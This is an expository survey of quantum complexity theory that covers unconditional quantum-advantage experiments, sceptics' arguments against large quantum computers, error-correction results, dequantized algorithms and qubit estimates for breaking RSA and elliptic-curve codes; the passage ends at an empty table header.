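Benedetti, Buhrman and Weggemans (2025), in *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity*, proved that for arbitrary sets, a classical player needs a number of samples proportional to 2^n to do noticeably better than guessing. With 16-bit strings, winning two-thirds of the time takes 16,384 different samples. But most such sets have superpositions that only exponentially long circuits can prepare, so an experiment has to use simpler sets, which changes what the theorem guarantees:

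| Choice of S | Limit on classical players | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary half of the strings | Need on the order of 2^n samples | None |
| Half selected by a pseudorandom scrambling of all strings | Polynomial-time programs do hardly better than guessing | One-way functions exist |
| Strings that share an even (or odd) number of 1s with a secret string u | Win with probability just above 1/2, given one sample per round | None |

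A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography relies on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. The main experiment in *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) used the sets in the last row, which come from Bernstein and Vazirani's problem. The referee can prepare these sets with a short circuit and check each answer immediately.

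The team played on Quantinuum's H2 computer with strings of up to 37 bits. The circuits for 37-bit strings had 55 qubits and about 228 two-qubit gates. The team used a new secret string in every round. In half the rounds the player returned a string, and in the other half the referee measured the state to check its preparation. The combined score is 1 for a perfect quantum player and at most slightly above 0.5 for a classical one. The measured score was above the classical limit at every string length. At 37 bits, a classical player would have a probability of about 0.0025 of scoring at least as high.

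The "exponentially large" violation in the paper's title is the ratio of the quantum score to the classical one. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the best classical player averages 1/(2^n − 1), or about 7 × 10^−12 for 37 bits. Any clearly positive quantum score is therefore billions of times larger, even though a classical player still wins about half the rounds. *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* (Starr, 2026), which reports the result's publication in *Nature Communications*, describes the classical limit correctly, but its headline could suggest that a classical computer never wins.

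The proof also assumes an honest referee. If both sides use untrusted devices, the devices can be coordinated to get a perfect score without any quantum computing. In the experiment, the same chip served as both referee and player. For strings of up to 15 bits, the team simulated a channel between the two by teleportation, which uses entangled pairs to move a state from one group of qubits to another. The chip had too few qubits to do this for longer strings. The result also depends on the team's definition of "classical", which includes players who measure the incoming qubits directly and process the resulting string on an ordinary computer.

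### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit's depth is its number of layers, which measures how long a computation takes when many gates work at once. In *Quantum advantage with shallow circuits*, Bravyi, Gosset and König (2017) proved without using an oracle that constant-depth quantum circuits can solve a problem that constant-depth classical circuits cannot.

Their problem is to find a string of bits z hidden in a formula q(x). The bits of x are arranged on a grid, and q(x) is the remainder on division by 4 when some of those bits are added to twice the products of some neighbouring pairs. The formula is linear on certain inputs x, meaning that q(x ⊕ y) = q(x) + q(y) for every y, where x ⊕ y is x with its bits flipped wherever y has a 1. A correct answer is any z for which q(x) = 2(x·z) on all of these inputs. If q(x) = 2x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂, for example, q is linear only on 00 and 11 and equals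 0 on both, so z can be 00 or 11.

The quantum circuit applies Hadamard gates, multiplies the amplitude of each x by i^q(x), applies Hadamard gates again and measures. In the example it outputs 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2. Each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on the grid, so the number of layers stays the same however large the grid is.

In a classical circuit whose gates each have two inputs, an output bit after five layers can depend on at most 32 input bits. But the correct outputs are correlated across the whole grid, in a way that depends on input bits that are far apart. Like players without entanglement in the CHSH game, shallow classical circuits cannot reproduce these correlations. Bravyi and colleagues showed that any classical circuit that succeeds with probability above 7/8 must have depth that grows at least in proportion to log n, even if its wires can connect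 distant points.

Later theorems removed several restrictions. *Average-Case Quantum Advantage with Shallow Circuits* (Le Gall, 2018) gave a task in which shallow classical circuits fail on almost all inputs. *Quantum advantage with noisy shallow circuits in 3D* (Bravyi, Gosset and colleagues, 2019) gave a version that tolerates noise if the qubits form a three-dimensional grid. *Quantum Advantage from Sampling Shallow Circuits* (2025) proved a separation for sampling, a question the original paper left open.

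### The price of certainty

None of these theorems shows that a quantum computer is faster than every classical one, since that would require separating BPP from BQP. Each limits some other resource, and without that limit the tasks are easy for an ordinary computer:

| Task | Resource that the theorem limits | What a classical computer can do without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden matching with 2^20 positions | Length of Alice's message | Send the whole string, about 131 kilobytes |
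| 12-qubit memory test | Memory kept between the two inputs | Match the score with 48 bytes |
| Complement sampling with 37-bit strings | Samples per round | Find u from 47 samples with over 99.9% probability |
| Finding z in the grid formula | Circuit depth | Solve it in polynomial time by Gottesman and Knill's method |

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bill Fefferman told Gizmodo that quantum advantage usually means solving a problem dramatically faster, whereas the 12-qubit experiment uses less memory. He still considered it a great strength that the result needs no unproved assumptions. The blogger mdrquantum, in *Quantum information supremacy*, calls the team's work groundbreaking but rejects claims that it means quantum computers will break RSA, a widely used public-key encryption system, sooner. Benedetti, Buhrman and Weggemans acknowledge that their advantage is not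 purely computational, because it disappears if the quantum player also receives ordinary samples.

Ashley Montanaro says of the memory task that "there is no hope that a better classical algorithm can be found" (quoted by The Quantum Insider in *UT Austin, Quantinuum Researchers Report 'Unconditional' Quantum Supremacy*, 2025). *The Power of Shallow-depth Toffoli and Qudit Quantum Circuits* (2024) makes a similar case for the constant-depth result, which is weaker than a separation from polynomial-time computation but is unconditional, which is rare in complexity theory. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that quantum computers will be useful, though they are better evidence on the physical question of whether a few real qubits can hold a state that no equally short classical record can replace. The remaining doubts about that question concern the devices, not the mathematics.

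## The extended Church–Turing thesis and the case against quantum computers

None of the experiments so far has needed a quantum computer large enough to factor long numbers, and some computer scientists and physicists have argued for decades that nobody will ever build one. Their case matters to complexity theory because it defends the extended Church–Turing thesis, which most theorists believed until Shor's algorithm appeared.

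### Two theses

The Church–Turing thesis, which dates to work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can, with no limit on time. Quantum computers do not contradict it. BQP lies inside PSPACE, so an ordinary computer can reproduce any quantum computation if given exponential time.

The extended Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a classical computer with randomness can simulate every physically realizable computer with at most polynomial slowdown. If some device solves a problem in n² steps, a classical computer may need n⁶ steps but not 2ⁿ. Aaronson points out that the original thesis did not mention efficiency. If the extended version were true, computer scientists could ignore physics, since no choice of hardware could change which problems are feasible.

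The extended thesis concerns how running time grows with problem size, so no single machine can refute it. A device with 98 qubits does a fixed amount of work, which a classical computer can also do in some fixed, perhaps enormous, time. Sampling experiments are therefore evidence against the thesis but cannot disprove it.

### The trilemma

Suppose that the extended thesis is true and that physics allows machines that run Shor's algorithm on numbers of any length. A classical computer could then simulate those machines with polynomial slowdown, and so could factor in polynomial time. At least one of these statements must therefore be true:

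- The extended Church–Turing thesis is false.
- Quantum mechanics fails for large systems, or something else in nature prevents large quantum computers.
- A classical computer can factor in polynomial time.

Aaronson wrote in 2004 that all three "seem like wild, crackpot speculations". His version of the middle statement says only that quantum mechanics must be modified. The wording here is broader because Gil Kalai, a leading sceptic, accepts quantum mechanics but expects noise to make quantum computers impossible.

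A fast classical factoring algorithm would remove the best-known evidence against the extended Church–Turing thesis. Quantum computers' ability to simulate molecules and materials would still count against the thesis, because nobody knows a fast general classical method for doing so. Most sceptics believe that factoring is hard for classical computers and conclude that quantum computers are impossible.

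Aaronson distinguishes this objection from three milder ones: that engineers will never manage to build the machines, that the speedup has little theoretical interest, and that it has little practical value. A person can hold any combination of these views, but the milder ones do not resolve the trilemma.

### Levin on precision

Leonid Levin, known for the Cook–Levin theorem, objects to quantum computing's reliance on tiny amplitudes. In an equal superposition of all 1,000-bit strings, each amplitude is about 2^−500, which has 150 zeros after the decimal point. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, Levin writes that "we have never seen a physical law valid to over a dozen decimals". He compares quantum computing to an imaginary machine that can multiply numbers of any length in one step. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 that such a machine could factor quickly, but only because each step may involve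 an exponential amount of work.

Aaronson replies that probabilities can be just as small. A thousand coin tosses produce any given sequence with probability 2^−1000, and nobody has to control the coins to 300 decimal places. Amplitudes and probabilities both evolve linearly, so small errors add rather than multiply, which is why Bernstein and Vazirani's bound requires so little precision. Levin's comparison fails because repeated squaring doubles the length of a number at every step and soon exceeds any fixed precision.

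Levin also argues that a failed quantum computer would teach physicists little, because they could not measure its state to prove that quantum mechanics had broken down. But to prove this, they would only have to show that the state was far from the predicted one. James Cronin and Val Fitch won the 1980 Nobel Prize in physics for showing that a supposed symmetry of nature fails, though they offered no replacement theory. A replacement for quantum mechanics could also make computers far more powerful rather than weaker, as the slightly nonlinear version that Abrams and Lloyd studied would.

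### Goldreich on the cost of preparing states

In *On Quantum Computing*, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich doubts that a model that counts every gate as one step adequately describes reality. He writes that he is not concerned with whether anyone will factor commercial-size numbers in our lifetime. According to Aaronson, Goldreich believes that the states in Shor's algorithm have an exponential "non-degeneracy" and so take exponential time to prepare. Goldreich also thinks that sceptics are not obliged to define this property.

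In the standard model, Shor's algorithm can factor a 2,048-bit number with a few billion gates. Goldreich's view therefore requires some gates to need enormously more resources when they act on certain states. Without a definition of those states, no experiment can test the claim.

### Dyakonov on continuous parameters

A thousand qubits have 2^1000 amplitudes, or about 10^300, each of which can vary continuously. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in a 2018 essay in IEEE Spectrum that nobody will ever control so many parameters. He had already attacked the theory of error correction in a 2006 paper. In *Quantum Computing Revisited*, Slee (2006) welcomed that paper as a more expert version of his own doubts.

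The operator of a quantum computer controls gates, not individual amplitudes. A circuit with a million gates has at most a few million adjustable settings. Similarly, a thousand coin tosses have 2^1000 possible joint outcomes, each with its own probability, yet one can toss the coins without setting each probability individually.

Error correction also turns continuous errors into discrete ones, which Naru News' *What is quantum error correction* describes as snapping a small drift into "it happened" or "it didn't". Suppose an imprecise gate gives a qubit an amplitude of 0.01 for an unwanted flip. The code's checks measure only whether a flip occurred. With probability 99.99% the result is "no", and the measurement removes the drift. Otherwise the result is "yes", the flip is complete, and the computer can undo it.

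### 't Hooft on a classical theory beneath quantum mechanics

Gerard 't Hooft, who won a Nobel Prize for work on particle physics, suspects that something like a deterministic cellular automaton underlies quantum mechanics. From this he derives the prediction, quoted by Aaronson, that no quantum computer will ever factor a large number faster, and in less space, than a classical machine could if its parts were as small and fast as the Planck scale allows (about 10^−33 centimetres and 10^−43 seconds).

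This prediction is much weaker than it sounds. A classical machine of that kind with a volume of one cubic metre would have about 10^105 parts and could perform about 10^148 operations per second. The best known classical method needs roughly 10^35 operations to factor a 2,048-bit number, so even a quantum computer that broke today's public-key codes would not refute 't Hooft's prediction. It would have to factor a number with some 20,000 digits in a second to beat the imaginary machine.

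A classical theory of this kind must also explain how separated players win the CHSH game 85% of the time. 't Hooft answers that the usual ideas of cause and locality may not apply at the smallest scales. Aaronson admits that he cannot understand 't Hooft's answer beyond that. Stephen Wolfram, who also favours a cellular automaton, explains the correlations by "long-range threads" between particles, but Aaronson argues that this breaks Wolfram's own requirement that the theory agree with relativity.

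### Where to draw the line

In *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing*, Aaronson asks sceptics to say exactly which quantum states they consider impossible. He calls a satisfactory answer a Sure/Shor separator, a set that contains every state already demonstrated in a laboratory (the "Sure" states) but no state sufficient to factor, say, a 500-digit number (the "Shor" states).

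The obvious rules for excluding quantum states fail. Excluding tiny amplitudes would rule out 10,000 separate photons, each polarized at 45 degrees, because every amplitude in their joint state is 2^−5000. Excluding entanglement among thousands of particles would rule out an equal superposition of 00…0 and 11…1, which Aaronson thinks sceptics should accept. Excluding only states with both features fails too, because applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit turns that superposition into an equal superposition of all strings with an even number of 1s, which has both.

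Existing rivals to quantum mechanics do not provide a separator either. In the theory of Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, superpositions collapse spontaneously, but each particle triggers a collapse only about once every 10^15 seconds. Even if these collapses affected the qubits, a machine with 10^10 particles could run for an average of 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, before one occurred.

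Aaronson's own candidate is the set of tree states, which can be written as formulas that start from single qubits and use a polynomial number of additions and tensor products (a tensor product places two independent groups of qubits side by side). Both examples above have short formulas. Aaronson used a method that Ran Raz had developed for classical formulas to prove that some states used in quantum error correction need formulas of size at least n^(c log n) for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial. For the states in Shor's algorithm, he could prove a similar bound only by assuming a conjecture in number theory.

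He does not believe that nature contains only tree states. His proposal shows what testable scepticism would look like and suggests testing it on error-correcting codes. However, his bound describes growth as the number of qubits increases, so it can't show that a code with a few dozen qubits is already outside the set of tree states.

### The threshold theorem

Error correction spreads one logical qubit over several physical ones to protect it from noise that enters at every step. If a code corrects any single fault in a block, the block fails only when at least two faults occur. For independent physical faults with probability p, the logical error rate is then about Cp² for some constant C. If C is 100, a physical error rate of 10^−3 gives a logical error rate of 10^−4. Encoding the logical qubits again lowers it to 10^−6, and a third round lowers it to 10^−10. But if p is 2%, the first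 round raises the error rate to 4%. In this example, the threshold below which encoding reduces errors is 1%.

Below the threshold, each round of encoding squares the factor by which the error rate is below the threshold, but multiplies the number of qubits only by a constant. The overhead therefore grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) dates the result to late 1996, with the condition that noise be neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. The limit on correlation is essential because if one event causes two faults in the same block with probability q, the first round cannot bring the logical error below about q, however small p is.

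### Kalai's two arguments

Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, bases his case on this condition. From about 2005 he looked for realistic kinds of noise that would defeat error correction. In a 2026 interview with Quantum Computing Report, he called the resulting conjectures fairly speculative and reduced them to the claim that entangled pairs of qubits must have correlated errors. For superconducting chips whose two-qubit gates fail about 0.5% of the time, he expects both qubits in an entangled pair to have errors together at a similar rate, even if they became entangled through other qubits. Independent noise would make such double errors about a hundred times rarer.

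Aram Harrow, who debated Kalai in a series of blog posts in 2012, replied that any argument against quantum fault tolerance must also explain why ordinary computers work, since they too protect information with imperfect parts. In *Quantum supremacy or classical control* (2012), Kalai concedes that this test is a major challenge and answers it with his first conjecture. He proposes that in any code that protects a qubit, the chance of a wrong logical state stays above some fixed level, however many physical qubits the code uses. Classical bits have no such limit, because one can copy them and take a majority vote.

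In his later argument, Kalai assumes standard, uncorrelated noise. He maintains that small noisy devices belong to a very weak computational class, too weak to produce the high-quality qubits that error correction requires. In *Quantum duel*, he acknowledges that this reasoning gives no precise barrier. When his opponent Matthias Christandl pressed him for one, he predicted that nobody will improve the quality of physical qubits and gates by two orders of magnitude.

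This argument does not justify inferring poor qubits from weak computing power. An error-correcting code needs each gate's error rate to be below a fixed threshold, but it does not need its parts to compute anything difficult. A theorem about what noisy devices compute as they grow therefore does not show that such low error rates are impossible.

### Larger codes with fewer errors

The distance of a code, d, determines how many errors it is certain to correct: one for distance 3, two for distance 5 and three for distance 7. For the codes in these experiments, the theory predicts a logical error rate proportional to

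(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold. Raising the distance by 2 should therefore divide the logical error rate by p_th/p.

In 2024 Google found this pattern on its superconducting Willow chip, where the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14 at each step from distance 3 to 5 to 7. In Live Science's *What is quantum error correction (QEC) and why is it so important?*, Joschka Roffe of the University of Edinburgh called it the first demonstration that quantum error correction "actually works".

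Physical gates improved too. Aaronson's November 2025 blog post *Quantum Computing* reports two-qubit gates with 99.92% accuracy on Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer Helios, and a record 99.99% by Oxford Ionics, though not in a large programmable machine. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (September 2026), Quantinuum described a compact code on Helios whose error rate fell by a factor of 4.52 from distance 3 to distance 6. The experiment tested only one of the two main types of stored state, the one expected to suffer more from Helios's noise.

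A month later, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported a much steeper fall on the same machine. They stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks and counted failures:

| Distance | Data qubits | Runs | Failures | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^−4 |
| 5 | 19 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^−5 |
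| 7 | 37 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^−6 |

The error rate falls by a factor of about 12 per step. Three failures is a small sample, but even if the same number of runs produced nearly nine failures on average, the distance-7 code's error rate would still be less than half the rate measured for the distance-5 code. According to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*, a comparable test on Willow gave an error rate of about 7.7 × 10^−4.

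Lavasani and colleagues also looked for correlations between the check results. Each result was noticeably correlated only with others in the same round or the rounds next to it, so they found no significant errors that persisted over time.

Storing logical qubits is easier than computing with them. When two logical qubits at distance 5 went through random sequences of gates, the error rate was about 7 × 10^−5 per gate, one-ninth of the rate at distance 3. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), called the advance impressive but said it was not yet clear whether errors would stay as low in more complex operations. Known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits, which is more than the total number of physical qubits in Helios.

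Results on IBM's superconducting processors are more mixed. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that larger codes had lower error rates on selected parts of a chip. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that the average component was good enough for larger codes to help, but a few bad qubits greatly reduced the benefit. The theorem uses a single error rate p, which does not capture this variation between qubits.

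### Errors that correction did not remove

On 17 November 2026 Google reported errors of the kind the threshold theorem's condition is meant to limit. Most earlier tests measured how well a code stores a qubit, which mainly reveals errors that spread across the chip. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for errors that persist over time.

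Their patch of qubits stores nothing and is built so that the results of all the checks of one type must multiply to +1. A decoder has to recover this known value from noisy measurements, and every two additional rounds let it correct one more error along the time direction. If the noise is uncorrelated, the chance of failure should shrink by a constant factor per round.

At first, each round cut the failure rate by a factor of about two. After roughly ten rounds, the factor dropped to about 1.1, so making failure ten times rarer took about 24 more rounds instead of three or four.

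The team traced the problem to qubits that heat up. A qubit uses the two lowest energy states of a small circuit. Google's chip already had a way to empty the third state, but not the fourth. A qubit that reached the fourth state stayed there for about 10 to 15 rounds and disrupted every check next to it. A simulation based on separately measured heating rates reproduced the failures without any adjustment. The team inspected the suspect qubit in 21 failed runs and found it in the fourth state in 11 of them and never in the third. If nothing were done about them, these errors would become the main limit on logical operations at about distance 11 to 13.

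Eickbusch and colleagues then changed the circuit so that qubits take turns holding data and performing checks, which lets the machine reset each qubit every two rounds. On a patch of 3 × 3 data qubits, the failure probability after 60 rounds fell to at most 3.2 × 10^−8, about a hundred times lower than before. However, the change made the error rate after ten rounds about ten times higher. The remaining failure probability came from a single burst of errors, which they attribute to ionizing radiation. Such bursts usually last about a millisecond, or roughly a thousand rounds.

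The report shows that correlated noise is real and that standard storage tests can miss it. This only weakly supports Kalai, though, because the errors came from individual qubits overheating, and the failures fell to a much lower level once the machine reset those qubits. Kalai's conjecture requires correlations that come with entanglement itself, which no change of circuit could remove. Radiation bursts are harder to fix, but they too have a cause outside the computation, and the new circuit has so far been tested only on a small patch.

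### Kalai's response in 2026

In an interview that Kalai discussed in March 2026, Aaronson said that Kalai had fewer and fewer ways left to be proved right. Kalai had predicted correlated errors at 50 to 100 qubits and hundreds or thousands of gates. Aaronson said that experiments had instead found that total accuracy was the product of the gates' accuracies, as expected if noise is uncorrelated.

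In *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing*, Kalai (2026) accepts this description of the scale but denies having predicted that total accuracy would fall faster than the product. He considers his conjectures undecided after twenty years. He repeats that Google's 2019 experiment may have been flawed and would like to examine the data behind its 2024 result. He agrees that he began by assuming quantum computing is impossible and worked backwards to the noise that would make it impossible.

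Kalai is right that total accuracy is a poor test of his conjecture. It largely measures how many runs contain no error, and errors that occur together affect fewer runs than the same number spread out evenly. Error-correcting codes are a better test. The distance-7 code on Helios has 37 data qubits, which form 666 pairs. If every pair suffered a joint error in 0.08% of rounds, matching the failure rate of the two-qubit gates, at least two pairs would be hit in about one round in ten. That would usually mean four or more errors, and the code is certain to correct only three, so the measured rate of five failures per million rounds would be very hard to explain. This estimate assumes that the conjecture covers pairs entangled only through other qubits. A narrower version could be consistent with the measured rate.

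His conjecture of a fixed lower limit on logical errors has also become less plausible. No experiment can refute it outright, because the limit could always lie below the lowest rate measured. But on Helios the limit can now be no higher than about 5 × 10^−6 per round. The prediction about physical qubits is less informative, since error correction can work without gates that are a hundred times better.

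Kalai also expects trouble to appear at hundreds or thousands of gates, perhaps even tens, and rejects the idea that it might appear only at millions. This makes his position more testable than those of the other sceptics, and the results so far count against it. The evidence is only partly independent, because the companies that build the machines ran the most important tests.

### Which theorems would survive

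If the sceptics turned out to be right, every correct proof in quantum complexity theory would still be correct. The effect on what the theorems say about the physical world would depend on why the machines had failed:

| Result | If noise prevents large machines | If quantum mechanics itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search needs about √N queries | Still a limit on real devices, which would be weaker than the model | Might not limit real devices, since a new theory could allow faster search |
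| Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time | True of ideal circuits, but no threat to codes | The same, unless the new theory also allows fast factoring |
| Finding ground-state energies is QMA-complete | Still describes the equations that physicists use for matter | Might not describe large systems |
| MIP* = RE and the failure of Connes's conjecture | Unaffected | Unaffected as mathematics |

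Some theorems about classical computers also have quantum proofs. For example, if two problems are in PP, so is the problem of deciding whether both answers are "yes". Three computer scientists first proved this in the early 1990s with a difficult argument about ratios of polynomials. Aaronson's proof takes a few lines, because a quantum computer with postselection has the same power as PP and can run one program after the other and check both answers. His lower bound for quantum computers that search for a local minimum, a point with no lower neighbour, likewise led to new lower bounds for classical computers. These classical results would be just as meaningful if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

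## Results about quantum computers that lost their value

Theoretical results about quantum computers can lose their value even if the machines work as planned. In most cases where this has happened, the proofs were sound, and the weak point was a comparison with existing software, an extrapolation from small cases, a guess about hardware or an unproved conjecture.

### A recommendation algorithm and its classical match

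An online shop can represent its customers' tastes as a table with m rows for customers and n columns for products. Recommendation software usually assumes that tastes follow a small number k of patterns, so each row is roughly a combination of k typical rows. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash gave a quantum algorithm that recommends a product in time polynomial in k and log(mn). The classical algorithms then known took time polynomial in m and n. For a million customers and a million products, log₂(mn) is only about 40, so the quantum algorithm looked like an exponential speedup on a commercially useful problem.

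Two years later Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, tried at Aaronson's suggestion to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one. She instead found a classical algorithm that did, with a running time also polynomial in k and log(mn). Researchers now call this kind of discovery dequantization.

The explanation lies in how the quantum algorithm gets its data. It must turn a customer's row into a quantum state very quickly, so Kerenidis and Prakash assumed a memory that stores a tree of partial sums next to each row. For the row (3, −4, 0, 12), the bottom of the tree holds the squares 9, 16, 0 and 144, the next level holds 25 and 144, and the top holds 169. A quantum computer can follow the tree down to prepare the amplitudes 3/13, −4/13, 0 and 12/13 in about log n steps.

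An ordinary computer can follow the same tree by tossing coins. It goes left with probability 25/169, then to the first entry with probability 9/25, so it reaches the first entry with probability 9/169. Measuring the quantum state gives each position with exactly these probabilities.

Such samples are enough for much linear algebra. To estimate the sum of the products of matching entries in two rows v and w, we draw a position i from v's tree and calculate 169 × w_i/v_i. If w is (1, 1, 1, 1), the result is about 56.3, −42.3 or 14.1, and the average weighted by the probabilities is 11, the correct sum. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy relative to the lengths of v and w does not depend on how many entries the rows have. Tang's algorithm samples a few rows and columns, finds the patterns in the small table they form, and uses them to sample from the customer's reconstructed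 row.

In the original comparison, therefore, the quantum algorithm had a specially prepared memory while the classical algorithms started from raw data. Tang and others soon dequantized algorithms for clustering, for principal component analysis (finding the main directions in which data vary) and for low-rank systems of equations. Juan Miguel Arrazola and colleagues ran some of the classical versions in 2019 and found them competitive only on very large tables with very few patterns. A smaller, polynomial quantum advantage may remain.

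### Why matrix inversion survived

In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm, now called HHL, for solving a system of N linear equations Ax = b. It outputs a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution x. It runs in time polynomial in log N, the number of nonzero entries per row of A, the inverse of the allowed error, and the condition number κ, which measures how much errors in b can grow in the solution.

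HHL treats A as the energy function of a physical system and simulates how it evolves. The algorithm uses this simulation to split b into parts that A only multiplies by a number λ, and to write each λ into spare qubits. It then multiplies each part's amplitude by a constant divided by λ, which succeeds only with some probability, and erases the spare qubits.

Tang's method is not fast for sparse invertible matrices because its running time grows with the rank of A, the number of independent rows. An invertible N × N matrix has rank N. HHL's running time depends instead on log₂ N, which is only 50 when N = 2^50. Sampling methods like Tang's would need at least 10^15 steps for a matrix of that size.

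There is a stronger reason to think that HHL will keep its advantage. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd proved that matrix inversion can express any quantum computation. Given a circuit of T gates, they define a unitary operation U that applies one gate and advances a clock. In 3T steps it runs the circuit, waits for T steps, undoes the circuit and returns to the start. They then choose

A = 1 − e^(−1/T) U.

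Just as 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + r + r² + …, the inverse of A is the sum of e^(−k/T) U^k over all k. The solution therefore contains the state of the computation after every step, much like Kitaev's history state. Measuring the clock has about a 12% chance of giving a time in the waiting period, when the finished answer is present. The condition number is only about 2T, so a classical algorithm that matched HHL on every sparse matrix would prove that BPP equals BQP. Nobody had proved a theorem like this for the recommendation algorithm.

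Some hopes for HHL have faded. A user can't read N amplitudes from a quantum state and must be able to prepare b efficiently. In many engineering calculations, κ also grows as the grid becomes finer. In 2016 Ashley Montanaro and Sam Pallister examined the finite element method, a standard way to calculate stresses and heat flow. They found at most a polynomial speedup when the number of dimensions is fixed.

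### Adiabatic optimization on twenty bits

In 2001 Farhi and colleagues simulated their adiabatic computer on random instances of exact cover, an NP-complete problem. Each clause names three bits, exactly one of which must be 1. For instances with up to 20 bits, the typical running time grew roughly as the square of the number of bits. They did not claim a proof, but if the trend had continued, the computer would have solved typical hard instances quickly.

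Data on only 10 to 20 bits cannot show whether growth is quadratic or exponential. Between 10 and 20 bits, n² and the exponential function 2^(0.2n) both grow by a factor of 4. Between 10 and 15 bits, they grow by factors of 2.25 and 2, a difference that random variation can easily hide. Between 10 and 1,000 bits, n² grows by a factor of 10,000 and the exponential by a factor of about 10^59.

Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Vazirani gave the first counterexamples the same year. They considered functions whose value mostly increases with the number of 1s in a string but is lowest when the string is all 1s. The computer settles near the all-zero string, and nearly every qubit must flip together for it to reach the correct answer. The gap between the two lowest energies becomes exponentially small, so the change from the starting system to the final one must be exponentially slow. Farhi and colleagues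 replied that a different path between the two systems avoids the problem in examples like this one.

The algorithm's problems on random instances were harder to fix. By 2010 Peter Young, Sergey Knysh and Vadim Smelyanskiy had used a classical simulation method to study exact cover with up to 256 bits. As the problem size grew, a larger share of instances showed an abrupt transition with a very small gap, and the trend suggested that nearly all large instances would. In 2012 Farhi himself and other researchers concluded that the standard adiabatic algorithm fails on two other random problems. One of these, a system of equations about whether sums of three bits are odd or even, is easy for an ordinary computer to solve by elimination.

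The theorem that adiabatic computers can run any quantum circuit is unaffected, because it does not depend on how the machine performs on random puzzles.

### A record that lasted a few months

In 2014 Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann proposed the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA). Its simplest version puts all candidate solutions into an equal superposition and rotates the phase of each amplitude by an angle proportional to the candidate's score. It then applies the same small rotation to every qubit, which causes interference that makes good candidates more likely to appear when the qubits are measured.

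Farhi and colleagues studied a quantum algorithm for satisfying as many equations as possible in a set that may contain conflicts. Each equation says whether the sum of three bits is odd or even, and no bit appears in more than D equations. Random bits satisfy half of the equations on average. Farhi and colleagues proved that their algorithm satisfies a fraction of at least 1/2 plus a constant times 1/D^(3/4), when the best classical guarantee was 1/2 plus a constant times 1/D.

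QAOA had a proved lead over the best known classical guarantee. In 2015, ten computer scientists, including Boaz Barak and Luca Trevisan, found a classical algorithm that achieves 1/2 plus a constant times 1/√D. Ignoring constants, for D = 10,000 the gain over guessing is 0.0001 for the older classical method, 0.001 for QAOA and 0.01 for the new classical algorithm. Farhi and colleagues then improved their analysis of QAOA, but their guarantee for all inputs still fell short of the new classical one by a factor of log D. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can improve on the new classical algorithm's gain by more than a constant factor.

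QAOA is still used as a heuristic, and its original guarantee is still correct, but its record had value only as long as nobody found a better classical algorithm. In a comment on his blog post *Quantum Computing*, Aaronson mentions a later case in which quantum algorithms for some optimization problems ran in the fourth root of the classical time. At least some of these advantages shrank back to Grover's square root when the classical algorithms improved.

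### How many qubits it takes to break a code

Shor's theorem does not show how many physical qubits a quantum computer needs to break RSA with a 2,048-bit number, the size in common use. A 2012 estimate was about a billion. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million, and in 2025 Gidney reduced it to under one million.

The last two estimates assume the same hardware, so the whole reduction comes from better methods. The 2019 design needs about 6,200 logical qubits to hold and multiply 2,048-bit numbers, while the 2025 design needs about 1,400. The newer design uses a method that Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher had introduced, which does the arithmetic on remainders from division by many small primes and keeps only an approximate total. It also packs idle logical qubits more tightly. However, it uses about 6.5 billion Toffoli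 gates, up from about 2.7 billion.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to reduce the number of physical qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. The design changes one assumption by allowing connections between distant qubits, which makes more compact error-correcting codes possible.

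Elliptic-curve codes, which protect Bitcoin and much web traffic, typically use 256-bit keys. The best known classical attack on such a key takes about 10^38 steps, compared with roughly 10^35 for 2,048-bit RSA. A quantum computer, however, would break the elliptic-curve key more easily than the RSA key, because Shor's algorithm would work with much shorter numbers. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that the elliptic-curve key could be broken with fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about one-seventieth of the gates in Gidney's RSA design. For security reasons they withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that circuits of this size exist without learning how they work. The same month, researchers at Caltech and the company Oratomic published an estimate for machines made of neutral atoms.

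| Code | Estimate | Physical qubits and time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
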